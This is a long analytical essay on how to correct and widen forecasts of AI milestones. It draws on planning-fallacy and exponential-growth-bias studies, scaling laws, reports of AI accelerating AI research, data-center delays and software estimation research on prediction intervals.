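Psychologists have found a more general reason why forecasts might underestimate fast progress. People tend to treat exponential growth as if it were closer to a straight line, an error called exponential growth bias. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, which outlines a planned review of studies on the bias, notes that it has been documented since the 1970s, even among people with advanced training in mathematics.

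The bias can affect people's view of the recent past as well as the future. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked participants to guess the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). Their average guesses rose in nearly a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

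The size of the error depends on how researchers ask the question. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, gave 459 students in Switzerland a scenario in which a country has 974 cases of a disease and the number grows by 26% a day, or doubles every three days. After 30 days the country would have about a million cases. Some students estimated the number of cases after 30 days, and others estimated how long it would take to reach a million. The students weren't supposed to use calculators.

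| How the growth was described | Question | Median answer | Correct answer | Share who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | 15,000 | About 1 million | 90% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | 256,000 | About 1 million | 67% |
| 26% a day | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubling every 3 days | Days until 1 million cases | 30 | 30 | 21% |

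The students who had to predict a level were badly wrong, but the median student who had to predict a date was right. AI forecasters face both kinds of question. A panel that predicts a test score or a time horizon for the end of next year is predicting a level, and exponential growth bias would make its answers too low. Todd described a mistake of this kind when he said he had thought about test scores in percentage points. Someone who knows that the time horizon doubles every four months and wants to know when it will reach a working month is answering the version of the question that students found easiest.

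Charts matter too, though less consistently. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of an imaginary epidemic and asked them to estimate the number of cases on day 30. The volunteers underestimated most when the chart had a linear scale and a tall vertical axis, which made the early growth look flat. On a logarithmic scale, their estimates were about right for the slowest-growing virus but still too low for the faster ones.

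These experiments tested students and members of the public, mostly on epidemics that multiplied within weeks, so they don't show how much the bias affects AI specialists. The bias also arises in intuitive estimates, so a forecaster who calculates the date from a doubling time doesn't have it, however slow the result looks on a chart. It would therefore be a mistake to move a calculated date earlier to correct for exponential growth bias, or later to correct for the planning fallacy, which also comes from estimating by intuition.

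### Where the steps come back in

Kokotajlo's distinction between steps and trends holds up reasonably well in these tests, but it exempts fewer AI forecasts from the planning fallacy than it seems to. One reason is that trends end, so a forecaster who extends one has to judge whether physical or research limits will stop it before it reaches the milestone.

Somebody also has to choose the trend, including the starting year for METR's data. Energy researchers have the same difficulty. *The structure of technological learning*, which examines the cost of equipment for making hydrogen, finds that different defensible models can give materially different forecasts even when they assume the same rate of learning. Wishful thinking can therefore affect the forecast through these choices, even though the arithmetic is mechanical.

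Comparing several formulas is only a partial safeguard. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six on data from 62 technologies. Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, did best. Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, was close behind, according to Farmer and Lafond. But a follow-up, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one of these laws predicts too much progress, the other usually does too, by a similar amount, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

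The most serious problem is that the trend often measures something other than the milestone. Moravec's 1988 forecast, for example, extended a hardware trend, which gave him no estimate of how long the remaining work would take. In the dialogue, Cotra said this forecast was looking good. Erdil pointed out that if human-level AI arrived around 2037, as Cotra then expected, the forecast of about 2010 would have been off by a factor of roughly two.

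Forecasts of when AI can do a job have a similar gap. Suppose the time horizon will reach a working month in 20 months, as in the earlier example with a four-month doubling time, and a company will then need another 12 months to turn such a system into a dependable replacement for a researcher. The uncorrected forecast is 32 months. Multiplying the 12 months by 1.25, a typical software time ratio, raises the total to 35 months, and doubling them raises it to 44. Doubling the whole forecast would give 64 months, but it would count the delays in the trend twice.

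The second part of that forecast depends on the kind of reasoning Cotra criticized in Kokotajlo. She suspected him of concluding that something was only a few years away because he could see how it would be done. She gave self-driving cars as an example of how this misleads. Vision systems had seemed good enough several years earlier, except in rare or deliberately confusing situations, but they had to get much bigger, and the cars needed a lot more tinkering, before the technology started to become practical.

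Events since the dialogue mostly fit the distinction, with measured ability arriving earlier than expected and products and imagined stages arriving later. In later comments on *AI timelines*, one participant, apparently Cotra, wrote that AI performance on tasks of a few hours had improved almost twice as fast as she expected, but that she had again overestimated how much people other than programmers would use AI. She had expected AI to book flights and restaurants well enough for her to use it before it could do coding tasks that take people more than an hour. Another participant, apparently Kokotajlo, noted that some stages of a short scenario he had written for the dialogue had come true a few months late. The split is similar in energy, where Quartz reports that costs have fallen faster than experts forecast while the adoption of renewable power has lagged.

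Erdil's expectations show how allowing for delay everywhere can make forecasts worse. He described a median future in which AI might win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in five years, and individual AI companies might earn around $30 billion a year in ten. The gold medal came after 20 months, a ratio of actual to predicted time of 0.33. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualized revenue of $100 billion, so at least one of them had passed $30 billion, for a ratio below 0.3. These were loose illustrations, not formal forecasts, but doubling the predicted times would have doubled the error.

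The question the three were answering is still open. Kokotajlo's four years run until November 2027, and AI can't yet do 99% of remote jobs. That milestone includes much work that no current test measures, so it depends more on steps than the Olympiad milestone did.

### Is AI a special case?

Project planners often have reasons to think the usual record doesn't apply to them. Flyvbjerg has found that planners who think their project is unique tend to do worse, a pattern he calls uniqueness bias. If they believe nothing comparable exists, they have no reason to look up how similar projects turned out. Flyvbjerg's finding seems to count against anyone who says that AI forecasts need no correction because AI is different.

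The planning fallacy does count against some AI forecasts. An executive who says that no earlier software project resembles an automated researcher, and then predicts a date from the company's own plan, is in the same position as Kahneman's textbook-writing team. The project may well be new in important ways, but it still has staff, dependencies and deadlines, and the company could compare the planned and actual dates of other ambitious projects it has finished.

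The argument from trends is different because it replaces one record of past cases with another. Kokotajlo compared AI progress with computer chips and solar power, and researchers have checked how forecasts in that reference class turned out. A forecaster can reasonably dispute the comparison, since the cost of a solar panel is a much simpler quantity than the ability to do a job, but can do so without claiming that AI resembles no past case at all.

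We also can't use uniqueness bias to predict how late a particular forecast will be. Planners may see a project as unique because it really is unusual, and unusual projects may be harder to finish on time whatever the planner believes. For an AI milestone, it is more useful to know how the forecaster arrived at the date. Software overruns are a poor guide if the date came from a measured trend and the milestone is a level on that trend. But if the forecaster also had to imagine what people would build after the trend reached that level, the planning fallacy applies to that part of the forecast.

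## Does progress driven by scaling escape overruns?

A forecaster can extrapolate a date from a trend without imagining the steps to get there, but the companies behind the trend still have to train models, order chips and build data centers, all of which can run late. Scaling, which means improving AI systems mainly by using more computing power and data, also has features that ordinary software development lacks, and some of them can make results arrive earlier.

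### What a scaling law predicts

With scaling, a company can calculate part of the result in advance. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. A scaling law relates the loss to the size of the training run. DeepMind researchers published the best-known version in 2022:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens should have a loss of about 1.94. Using ten times as many of both takes about 100 times as much computation and should lower the loss to 1.81. The loss can't fall below 1.69, so the hundredfold increase in computation halves the loss's distance from that minimum.

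A company can fit such a formula to small, cheap models and predict the loss of a large one before paying for it. But the formula doesn't predict when the company will have enough chips for the training run, or how long its engineers will need to get it working.

OpenAI's scaling may have run late. A METR analysis found that the loss of OpenAI's models began to fall faster around March 2026. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up its initial training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw treats this as the default explanation, not an established fact. If it is right, the recent burst of progress came partly from finishing a late project, and a forecaster who extrapolated from those few months would predict too much progress.

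Loss is also a poor guide to what a model can do. Ho and colleagues note that scores on a single test are especially hard to forecast before they start to rise steeply. They also think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because few systems do well on them. At their rate of 0.55 capability units a year, a 0.3-unit overestimate would make the predicted date of a 50% score about six and a half months too late. This could explain why some milestones arrive earlier than forecast, even if the pace of progress hasn't changed.

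The combined index is steadier, but its forecasts become less precise when converted into abilities. The 95% confidence interval for its yearly rise runs from 0.45 to 0.67 units, so the upper end is about 1.5 times the lower. Ho and colleagues extended the trend to October 2028 and got a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks, so the upper end is more than 11 times the lower.

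Larger training runs don't guarantee sudden gains either. Greenblatt observed in August 2025 that companies had completed several runs much bigger than GPT-4's and greatly expanded reinforcement learning without a very large jump in ability.

### The first of several teams

Competition can produce a milestone on time even when each team usually finishes late. Suppose five teams are working towards the same result, and each estimates 12 months. If the ratio of actual to estimated time follows a lognormal distribution with a median of 1.35 and a sigma of 0.5, a typical team takes about 16 months and has a 27% chance of finishing within 12. If the teams are independent, the chance that at least one finishes within 12 months is about 80%.

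The typical date of the first success is the time at which there is an even chance that all five teams are still working. Each team then has an 87% chance of still working, since 0.87^5 ≈ 0.5. On the bell curve for the logarithm, 13% of outcomes fall more than 1.13 standard deviations below the middle. The first finish is therefore at 1.35 × e^(−1.13 × 0.5), or about 0.77 of the estimate, a little over nine months.

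AI companies are not independent, though. They read the same papers, hire each other's staff, and rely on TSMC to manufacture nearly all of their advanced chips, so a shortage there would delay them all. We can model this by splitting the variation in the teams' log ratios into a part shared by all five and a part specific to each team.

| Share of the variation that is common | Typical first finish, compared with the estimate |
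|---|---|
| None | 0.77 |
| Half | 0.90 |
| Three-quarters | 1.01 |
| All | 1.35 |

When about three-quarters of the variation is common to all five teams, the advantage of having five only just offsets their optimism. With shared methods, a discovery by one team can also shorten the work of the other four, a benefit the table leaves out.

Close rivals also limit how far one company's delay can push back a milestone. The ten best systems on Ho and colleagues' index were only four or five months of progress apart. If the leader is delayed, a rival should reach the same level a few months after the leader would have, unless the same problem has delayed both.

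This correction applies only to forecasts based on a typical team's plan. METR's trend is based on the leading systems, so it already includes the effect of competition. A forecaster who moved a date from that trend earlier to allow for competition would count that effect twice.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI systems now help build their successors, so progress may be faster than a trend fitted to earlier years would predict. The strongest evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before.

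EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR estimated progress since October 2025 to be 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. For this estimate, a team equivalent to 2.5 full-time staff studied Anthropic's internal test results and training data and interviewed employees between 12 August and 29 October. Other ways of analyzing the tests gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

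The table shows how much each figure would change the date of a milestone that was 24 months away at the old pace, if the new pace lasted.

| Basis | Speed-up | Time to the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest result from METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 | 22 months |
| Other companies' models included | 1.4 | 17 months |
| Main estimate from Anthropic's index | 1.9 | 13 months |
| METR's overall judgment | 2 | 12 months |
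| Top of the range that wouldn't surprise METR | 3 | 8 months |

METR had no decisive evidence that AI caused most of the acceleration, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of it AI caused. METR ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. Other causes probably contributed in late 2025. Anthropic's models may also have become too closely fitted to the tests, and the company's unusually slow progress in earlier years may make its recent pace look faster. AI systems had not yet carried out major training tasks on their own.

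Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" because the information could help other developers. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. A software buyer would be unlikely to accept an estimate with so much of the evidence withheld, though METR is independent of Anthropic and disclosed what kinds of evidence were missing.

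Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that doubling the overall rate of progress would require researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Capability grows through more training computation and through better methods. If better methods account for half of progress, they have to improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2. If they account for two-thirds, the required speedup is 2.5 times. But finding better methods takes computing power for experiments as well as labor. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labor, so tripling it requires researchers to work nine times as fast.

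Cotra's range at this point is four to nine times. She raises it to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Anthropic's staff gave estimates as high as 12 times in informal polls, which she finds surprisingly consistent with her figure. METR gave the polls little weight, and Becker and colleagues' trial with developers is a reason for caution about self-reports.

METR's assessment changed other forecasts within days. On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that all of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development. By this they mean roughly an AI that a company would fire all its human researchers to keep, even if they were the best in the world. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the earliest date, had given only a 50% chance of such a system before 2029. The team also gave a 35–65% chance that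 AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

Their methods gave dates up to about 16 months apart, and most of the methods rely heavily on information from one company. Selecting the runs of their model that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027. A simpler extrapolation of AI's research judgment gave July or September 2027, and an extrapolation of how much faster staff say they work gave mid-2028. A true speed-up of 1.3 times, the lower end of METR's range, would have been much less surprising because, according to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

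By contrast, Google's safety report for its new model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google, although AI has automated some parts of the work. Anthropic could be further ahead in using AI for research, or its gains on tests could overstate its gains in research as a whole. The redactions make it hard for outsiders to decide between these explanations.

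### Data centers and release dates

Adding computing power requires construction projects, and some of these have overrun. At a site in Abilene, Texas, built for OpenAI, the developer Crusoe started work on the first two buildings in June 2024 and expected them to have power in the first half of 2025. OpenAI was running early workloads there by July 2025, and Crusoe announced at the end of September that the buildings were live. The work took about 1.05 to 1.25 times as long as planned, depending on which event counts as completion. Ordinary software projects overrun their schedules by similar proportions.

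In November 2025 CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, told investors that an outside developer was late with a data center. The company cut its planned capital spending for the year from $20–23 billion to $12–14 billion and moved much of the difference into 2026.

Construction can also finish early. xAI says others told it that its first large computing cluster in Memphis would take 24 months. It had the cluster running in 122 days in 2024, a time ratio of about 0.17. It avoided much of the usual wait by using an existing factory building and bringing in gas turbines before it had a full grid connection. These are individual cases, so we can't calculate an average overrun from them.

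Model releases slip too. In July 2024 Musk said xAI would release Grok 3 at the end of the year, but it came out on 17 February 2025, a time ratio of about 1.3. Meta previewed its largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, in April 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta had postponed the release from April to June and then to the autumn or later, and Meta had still not released it by the end of the year. Neither delay stopped progress at the frontier, because other companies released strong models in the meantime. Forecasts about a particular company's model should therefore allow for more delay than forecasts about the best model from any company.

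A forecast based on a past trend already includes past construction delays, so delays matter only if they get worse. Each generation of data centers is much larger than the last, and a company that once needed a spare factory may now need a new power plant. If waiting times grow with size, progress could slow even though the scaling laws still hold.

### Amdahl's law

Even very capable AI can speed up a project only as far as the rest of the work allows. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl described this limit for computers with many processors. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

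overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that part is 10 times as fast | Overall speed-up if that part takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |

Suppose a new system needs six months of research and then 18 months of construction. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the total falls from 24 months to 18.6. If construction then takes 1.25 times as long as planned, the total rises to 23.1 months, which erases most of the gain. AI can thus shorten a project, but when the slowest part makes up nearly all the remaining time, the whole project overruns by almost the same percentage as that part does.

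The law also provides a check on the Anthropic figures. For methods to improve three times as fast, AI would have to speed up at least two-thirds of the research, even if it did that part instantly. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, weighted by human working time, up from under 1% in February. If AI had sped up only that 26%, the research could have become at most 1.35 times as fast.

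The two figures are still compatible if AI also greatly speeds up work that people lead, or if its share rose quickly after August. Amdahl's law may also be too strict for research, because it treats the amount of each kind of work as fixed. When coding takes less time, researchers can write more careful code and waste fewer experiments, so extra labor can replace some computing power. Cotra's square-root model allows for this. If researchers work ten times as fast with the same computing power, discovery is 3.2 times as fast in her model, but 1.8 times as fast under Amdahl's law if half the time is spent waiting for experiments.

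### Time horizons inside the companies

Ramez Naam, a novelist known for accurate early forecasts about solar power, doubts that progress is accelerating as much as these figures suggest. He made a skeptic's case in September in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). In November he compared the horizons implied by benchmarks (standard tests) with OpenAI's and Google's data on their own research work.

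Naam converted the leading model's index score on 1 September into an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours. His central estimate for OpenAI's internal tasks was only about 12 minutes, and his estimate for Google's was about 9 minutes, so the converted horizon was 133 and 177 times as long. When he used the same models on both sides of the comparison, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. The ratios were 111 and 114 when he used the horizons in AI 2027. He also found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either forecast implied.

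The internal data come from OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. The Rundown AI reports agents' success rates on tasks that researchers delegated to them. We can fit these rates with the S-shaped curve that METR uses, assigning each group of tasks the midpoint of its length range on a logarithmic scale.

| Month in 2026 | Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
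|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

This rough calculation agrees with Naam on the 80% horizon, which is very short and hardly grew. But the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, within the four-to-seven-month range from METR's tests. The curve became flatter, so agents improved a lot on long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The 80% figures are less certain because they come from extending the curve far below two hours.

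OpenAI's mix of tasks also changed during those months, so better choices about what to delegate could explain part of the improvement. A changing mix can also hide progress. Cotra, in a conversation with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, described how this would affect a count of software issues that AI solves. Once AI can handle one kind of issue, people hand over every issue of that kind and are left with those AI can't solve (Cotra and Narayanan, in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*). If OpenAI's researchers delegate harder work as agents improve, the success rate will rise more slowly than ability.

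Averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. An agent that can monitor a training run unsupervised may still need close supervision when it writes inference software.

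Naam responds to three objections, one of which is that the capability index may not be the best measure. His benchmark figures are converted from index scores, which magnifies small errors. But by Ho and colleagues' formula, the score would have to be wrong by about 0.95 units to produce a ratio of 33. That is more than a year and a half of progress, so errors in the index alone are unlikely to explain the gap.

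Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, which could explain part of the ratio of 133, because that ratio compares OpenAI's work with the best model from any company. Such a lead can't explain the ratio of 33, which compares the same models on tests and at work. Anthropic may still use its models better, but it hasn't published comparable data, which Naam criticizes.

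The objection about impossible tasks is stronger. Unlike METR's test tasks, some of the tasks a researcher delegates may be too badly specified or misguided for anyone to complete. Suppose 15% of delegated tasks are impossible, whatever their length. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, an agent would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones. With the slope from the earlier example of METR's curve, this would cut the 80% horizon from a quarter to a sixteenth of the 50% horizon on the possible tasks. A 15% share of impossible tasks could therefore explain a factor of four at 80% success, but a factor of about eight in Naam's ratio of 33 would remain unexplained.

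Naam's comparison is therefore good evidence that a benchmark horizon greatly overstates the length of real tasks that an agent completes reliably. It is weaker evidence that progress on real tasks is slow, because OpenAI's figures for 50% success grew about as fast as METR's trend.

### One success or dependable work

The difference between the two horizons helps explain which milestones scaling brings forward. Some milestones require AI to succeed only once. If an agent has a 1% chance of proving a theorem and a computer can check each proof, 300 independent attempts give it a 95% chance of at least one success. More computing power allows more attempts, any company can be the first to succeed, and nobody has to organize a new project around the result. Mathematical proofs and many test scores have these features, so a forecaster should be reluctant to add a software overrun to the dates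 for these milestones.

Doing a job is closer to the opposite case. An agent that has an 80% chance of getting each step right will complete 20 steps in a row without a mistake only about 1% of the time. People can catch the mistakes, but then the work goes only as fast as they can check it. Somebody also has to connect the system to the organization's records, decide what it may do unsupervised and win over the staff. These are ordinary projects, and software overruns are a reasonable guide to how late they will be.

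Narayanan argues that such work limits how fast AI can progress. He thinks AI systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases inside real organizations, where data accumulate slowly and mistakes are expensive. He gives this as a reason why tools that write research reports have worked better than agents that shop online. Cotra replied that training on games, code and other simulated tasks might carry over to messier work, in which case companies could avoid much of the wait for real-world data. Narayanan agreed that such carryover would be evidence against his view.

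They also agreed on a test, which was an agent reliable enough for a task like planning a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. Narayanan said such an agent would convince him because he expected costs to fall quickly, but he had seen no sign that more computing power alone would make agents reliable. He would have predicted an 80% horizon that stayed near 15 minutes while the 50% horizon more than doubled.

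Milestones about computing power depend on projects most directly. A forecast that a company will have a data center of a given size by a given date is a construction schedule, and should allow for delay like any other. A company's automated researcher falls in between. It needs dependable agents and new data centers, but any of several companies may build it, and AI already helps with part of the work. The forecaster has to estimate dates for the agents and the data centers separately, because halving the research time doesn't shorten the wait to connect a data center to power.

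## How should an AI milestone date be corrected, and how wide should its range be?

A forecaster who has separated the trend in a forecast from the projects that follow it can correct each part by a different amount. These corrections move the middle of the forecast, but planners also need to know how far off the date could be. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. If someone gives many 90% intervals, about nine in ten should contain the outcome, but in software far fewer do.

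### How often software ranges hold

In *Better Sure than Safe?*, Jørgensen, Teigen and Moløkken examined 13 student projects whose members gave a 90% interval for the effort each activity would take. On average, 62% of a project's intervals contained the actual effort. Developers on three industrial projects gave a minimum and maximum effort for each activity and thought a result outside that range was very unlikely. Only 33%, 44% and 21% of the results, respectively, fell within the range.

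Technical knowledge didn't improve the estimates. The researchers also had 20 professionals estimate a project that had taken about 2,400 hours. Only two of the 20 individual 90% intervals included the actual figure, and both came from managers who dealt with contracts and customers. The developers had broken the work down in much more detail, which may have led them to leave activities out.

NASA's Software Engineering Laboratory suggested that projects at this stage halve the estimate for the minimum and double it for the maximum. If we apply this rule to the 20 estimates, eight of the ranges reach 2,400 hours, one only just. The other 12 fall short because the estimates themselves were too low. A forecaster therefore has to correct the middle of a forecast as well as its width.

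People also seem to pay little attention to the stated probability. In another experiment, 105 students in different groups estimated a programming task and gave 50%, 75%, 90% or 99% intervals, depending on their group. The median width was 80% of the estimate in the 50% group and 70% in each of the others, although a 99% interval should be almost four times as wide as a 50% one. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* describes a consistent result, in which 90% intervals were too narrow, 70% intervals were about right, and 50% intervals were too wide.

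It is therefore safer to assume that an expert's 90% range has about a 60–70% chance of containing the outcome. If errors follow a bell curve centered on the estimate, a range that holds 62% of outcomes has to be 1.9 times as wide to hold 90%. That multiplier is only a rough guide, because one of the industrial projects would have needed ranges almost nine times as wide.

Estimators have a reason to keep their ranges narrow, since wide ones can make them look less competent. Jørgensen and colleagues showed 37 software professionals the records of two imaginary developers who both claimed 90% confidence. One gave narrow ranges that contained the actual outcome three times out of five, and the other gave wide ranges that contained it four times. Thirty-five of the professionals preferred the one with narrow ranges. One real developer feared that managers would see a wide range as "a total lack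 of competence". An AI forecaster who says a milestone could take anywhere from two to ten years may also look less expert than one who says 2028.

Feedback improves estimators' ranges, but slowly. Jørgensen and Moløkken's *Eliminating Over-Confidence in Software Development Effort Estimates* describes an experiment in which 12 professionals gave 90% intervals for the effort needed for 30 tasks and learned the actual effort after each one. Their intervals contained 64% of outcomes for the first ten tasks, 70% for the next ten and 81% for the last ten. People who forecast AI milestones years ahead may wait a decade for that much feedback.

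### How often AI ranges hold

There is much less evidence on AI forecasters' ranges. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks its members for 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, so about half of outcomes should fall between a member's lowest and highest figures. But the panel began only in June 2025, and many of its questions concern 2030 or 2040.

One expert's range leaves out much of the uncertainty in the panel's answers. Tetlock and Karger found that experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts accounted for 49% of the total variation, and disagreement between experts for the other 51%. If "variation" means variance, a range that includes the disagreement is about 1.4 times as wide as a typical expert's.

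In January 2026, Cotra's 20th percentile for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was about 15 hours, and her 80th was about 40. By March she expected more than 100 hours. A 20th-to-80th percentile range should miss 40% of the time, so one miss would not prove that hers was too narrow. But 40 hours is only 1.4 doublings above 15, or less than six months of progress at four months per doubling, so her range left little room for the pace to change over almost a year.

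Some AI forecasts give the probability of an event instead of a range. The survey of 421 people included questions about whether, during 2025, OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' risks. According to Epoch AI, the median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. If the events were independent, the forecasts implied about a 12% chance that all three would happen, so the result is only weak evidence that the forecasts were too low.

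METR's November estimate of Anthropic's acceleration surprised the AI Futures Project. That estimate could be too high, but a forecaster surprised in this way should consider widening future ranges as well as moving the dates.

### The cone of uncertainty

Many software managers expect estimates to become more accurate as a project progresses. A well-known diagram, the cone of uncertainty, shows this as a narrowing range. Construx's *The Cone of Uncertainty* explains that an estimate made when the project is only an idea can be too high or too low by a factor of four. Most of the narrowing happens in the first 20–30% of the schedule, as the team decides what to build.

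A book chapter, also called *The Cone of Uncertainty*, traces the diagram to Barry Boehm's 1981 book. In a footnote there, Boehm explains that he set the original ranges subjectively. He meant them to contain 80% of outcomes. Later writers treated the diagram as an empirical finding.

Little (2006), in *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty*, tested the cone against projects at the software company Landmark Graphics. The accuracy of duration estimates followed a lognormal distribution, and the range of uncertainty stayed nearly the same throughout a project. Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues likewise found that later cost estimates were not necessarily more accurate.

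Part of the cone's shape comes from arithmetic. Shape of Code's *How large an impact does social conformity have on estimates?* (2021) includes an analysis of 882 estimates from 121 completed Landmark projects. A team halfway through a project can't sensibly estimate a total below the time it has already spent, so its estimate can't be too low by more than a factor of two. At 80% of the way through, the limit is a factor of 1.25. The largest possible underestimate therefore shrinks even if the team has learned nothing about the remaining work.

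Construx calls the cone a best case and says the range will not narrow unless the team removes sources of variation. That is reasonable advice, but it means a manager can't use the cone to tell how accurate a particular estimate is.

AI forecasters can make the same mistake when they see dates converge. Suppose forecasts always underestimate the remaining wait by a third. A forecast made 36 months before the milestone is then 12 months too early, while one made three months before is only one month too early, although the time ratio is 1.5 in both cases. To tell whether forecasters are improving, we have to compare the time ratios of forecasts made at different dates, including the early ones.

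### How the question changes the answer

One way to get better ranges in software is to ask estimators for probabilities instead of a minimum and maximum. In *Realism in Assessment of Effort Estimation Uncertainty*, Jørgensen tested this on 70 projects at two Norwegian companies. For 47 randomly chosen projects, estimators gave a minimum and maximum that they were 90% sure would contain the actual effort. For the other 23, they gave the probabilities that the project would take more than half and less than twice the estimated effort.

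| Question | Average confidence | Share that proved correct |
|---|---|---|
| Give a 90% range | 90% | 74% |
| Give the probability of passing a fixed value | 88% | 87% |

The second question removed nearly all the overconfidence, even though the estimates for those projects had larger errors. Jørgensen thinks this question is easier to answer from memory. A manager may recall that about one in ten past projects took more than twice the estimate, which gives the probability directly. To find a 90% maximum, the manager has to rank past projects by overrun and choose the right one. Answers to the second question were no better than answers to the first at showing which projects were more uncertain.

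AI surveys also ask both kinds of question. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), researchers asked for dates gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years. The answers of those asked for probabilities over fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, implied a 50% chance within 34 years.

Changing the question therefore doubled the predicted wait, a much larger effect than an ordinary software overrun. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they give both equal weight. The software result concerns the width of the range, not its middle, so it doesn't favor asking for probabilities when estimating the middle. The fixed periods could also act as anchors, since a respondent who sees "50 years" may assume a wait that long is plausible.

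The effect can be far larger for small probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes a 2023 survey about human extinction by 2100. When respondents answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw examples of other unlikely events, the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

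A survey can ask half its respondents each version, as Grace and colleagues did, and publish both answers. A range is also more informative than a median alone, and AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving readers a period instead of just the median year. It puts the experts' most likely dates for full automation at 2048 to 2103. The confidence interval around a survey's average is different from such a range. It narrowed between the 2022 and 2023 surveys because more people took part, not because they agreed more.

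### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting turns the outside view into a calculation. The forecaster chooses a group of similar finished cases and divides the actual result by the prediction in each one. Multiplying the new estimate by the median ratio gives the corrected forecast, and multiplying it by the 5th and 95th percentile ratios gives a 90% range. The forecaster then adjusts the result only if there is a specific reason to think the new case is different.

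Jørgensen and Moløkken tested whether remembering past errors would be enough. Nineteen teams at one company estimated the effort for the same web project and gave a minimum and maximum that they were "almost sure" would contain the actual effort. Nine first recalled how far off the estimates for similar projects had been.

On average, the nine teams that recalled similar projects thought that 61% of such projects had overrun by at least 25%, and that 34% had overrun by more than 50%. Yet these teams' average maximum was 146% of the estimate, about the same as the 150% given by teams that hadn't recalled anything. By their own account, about a third of similar projects had exceeded the maximum that they were almost sure wouldn't be exceeded. Their minimum was higher, averaging 88% of the estimate compared with 71% for the other teams. Their ranges were therefore narrower, even though their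 memories gave them good reason to raise the maximum.

The same paper also describes Canadians who usually sent in their tax forms about two weeks before the deadline but expected to finish a month before it this time. Only 30% finished by the date they predicted. Calculating the correction from the records is therefore better than asking people to keep the records in mind.

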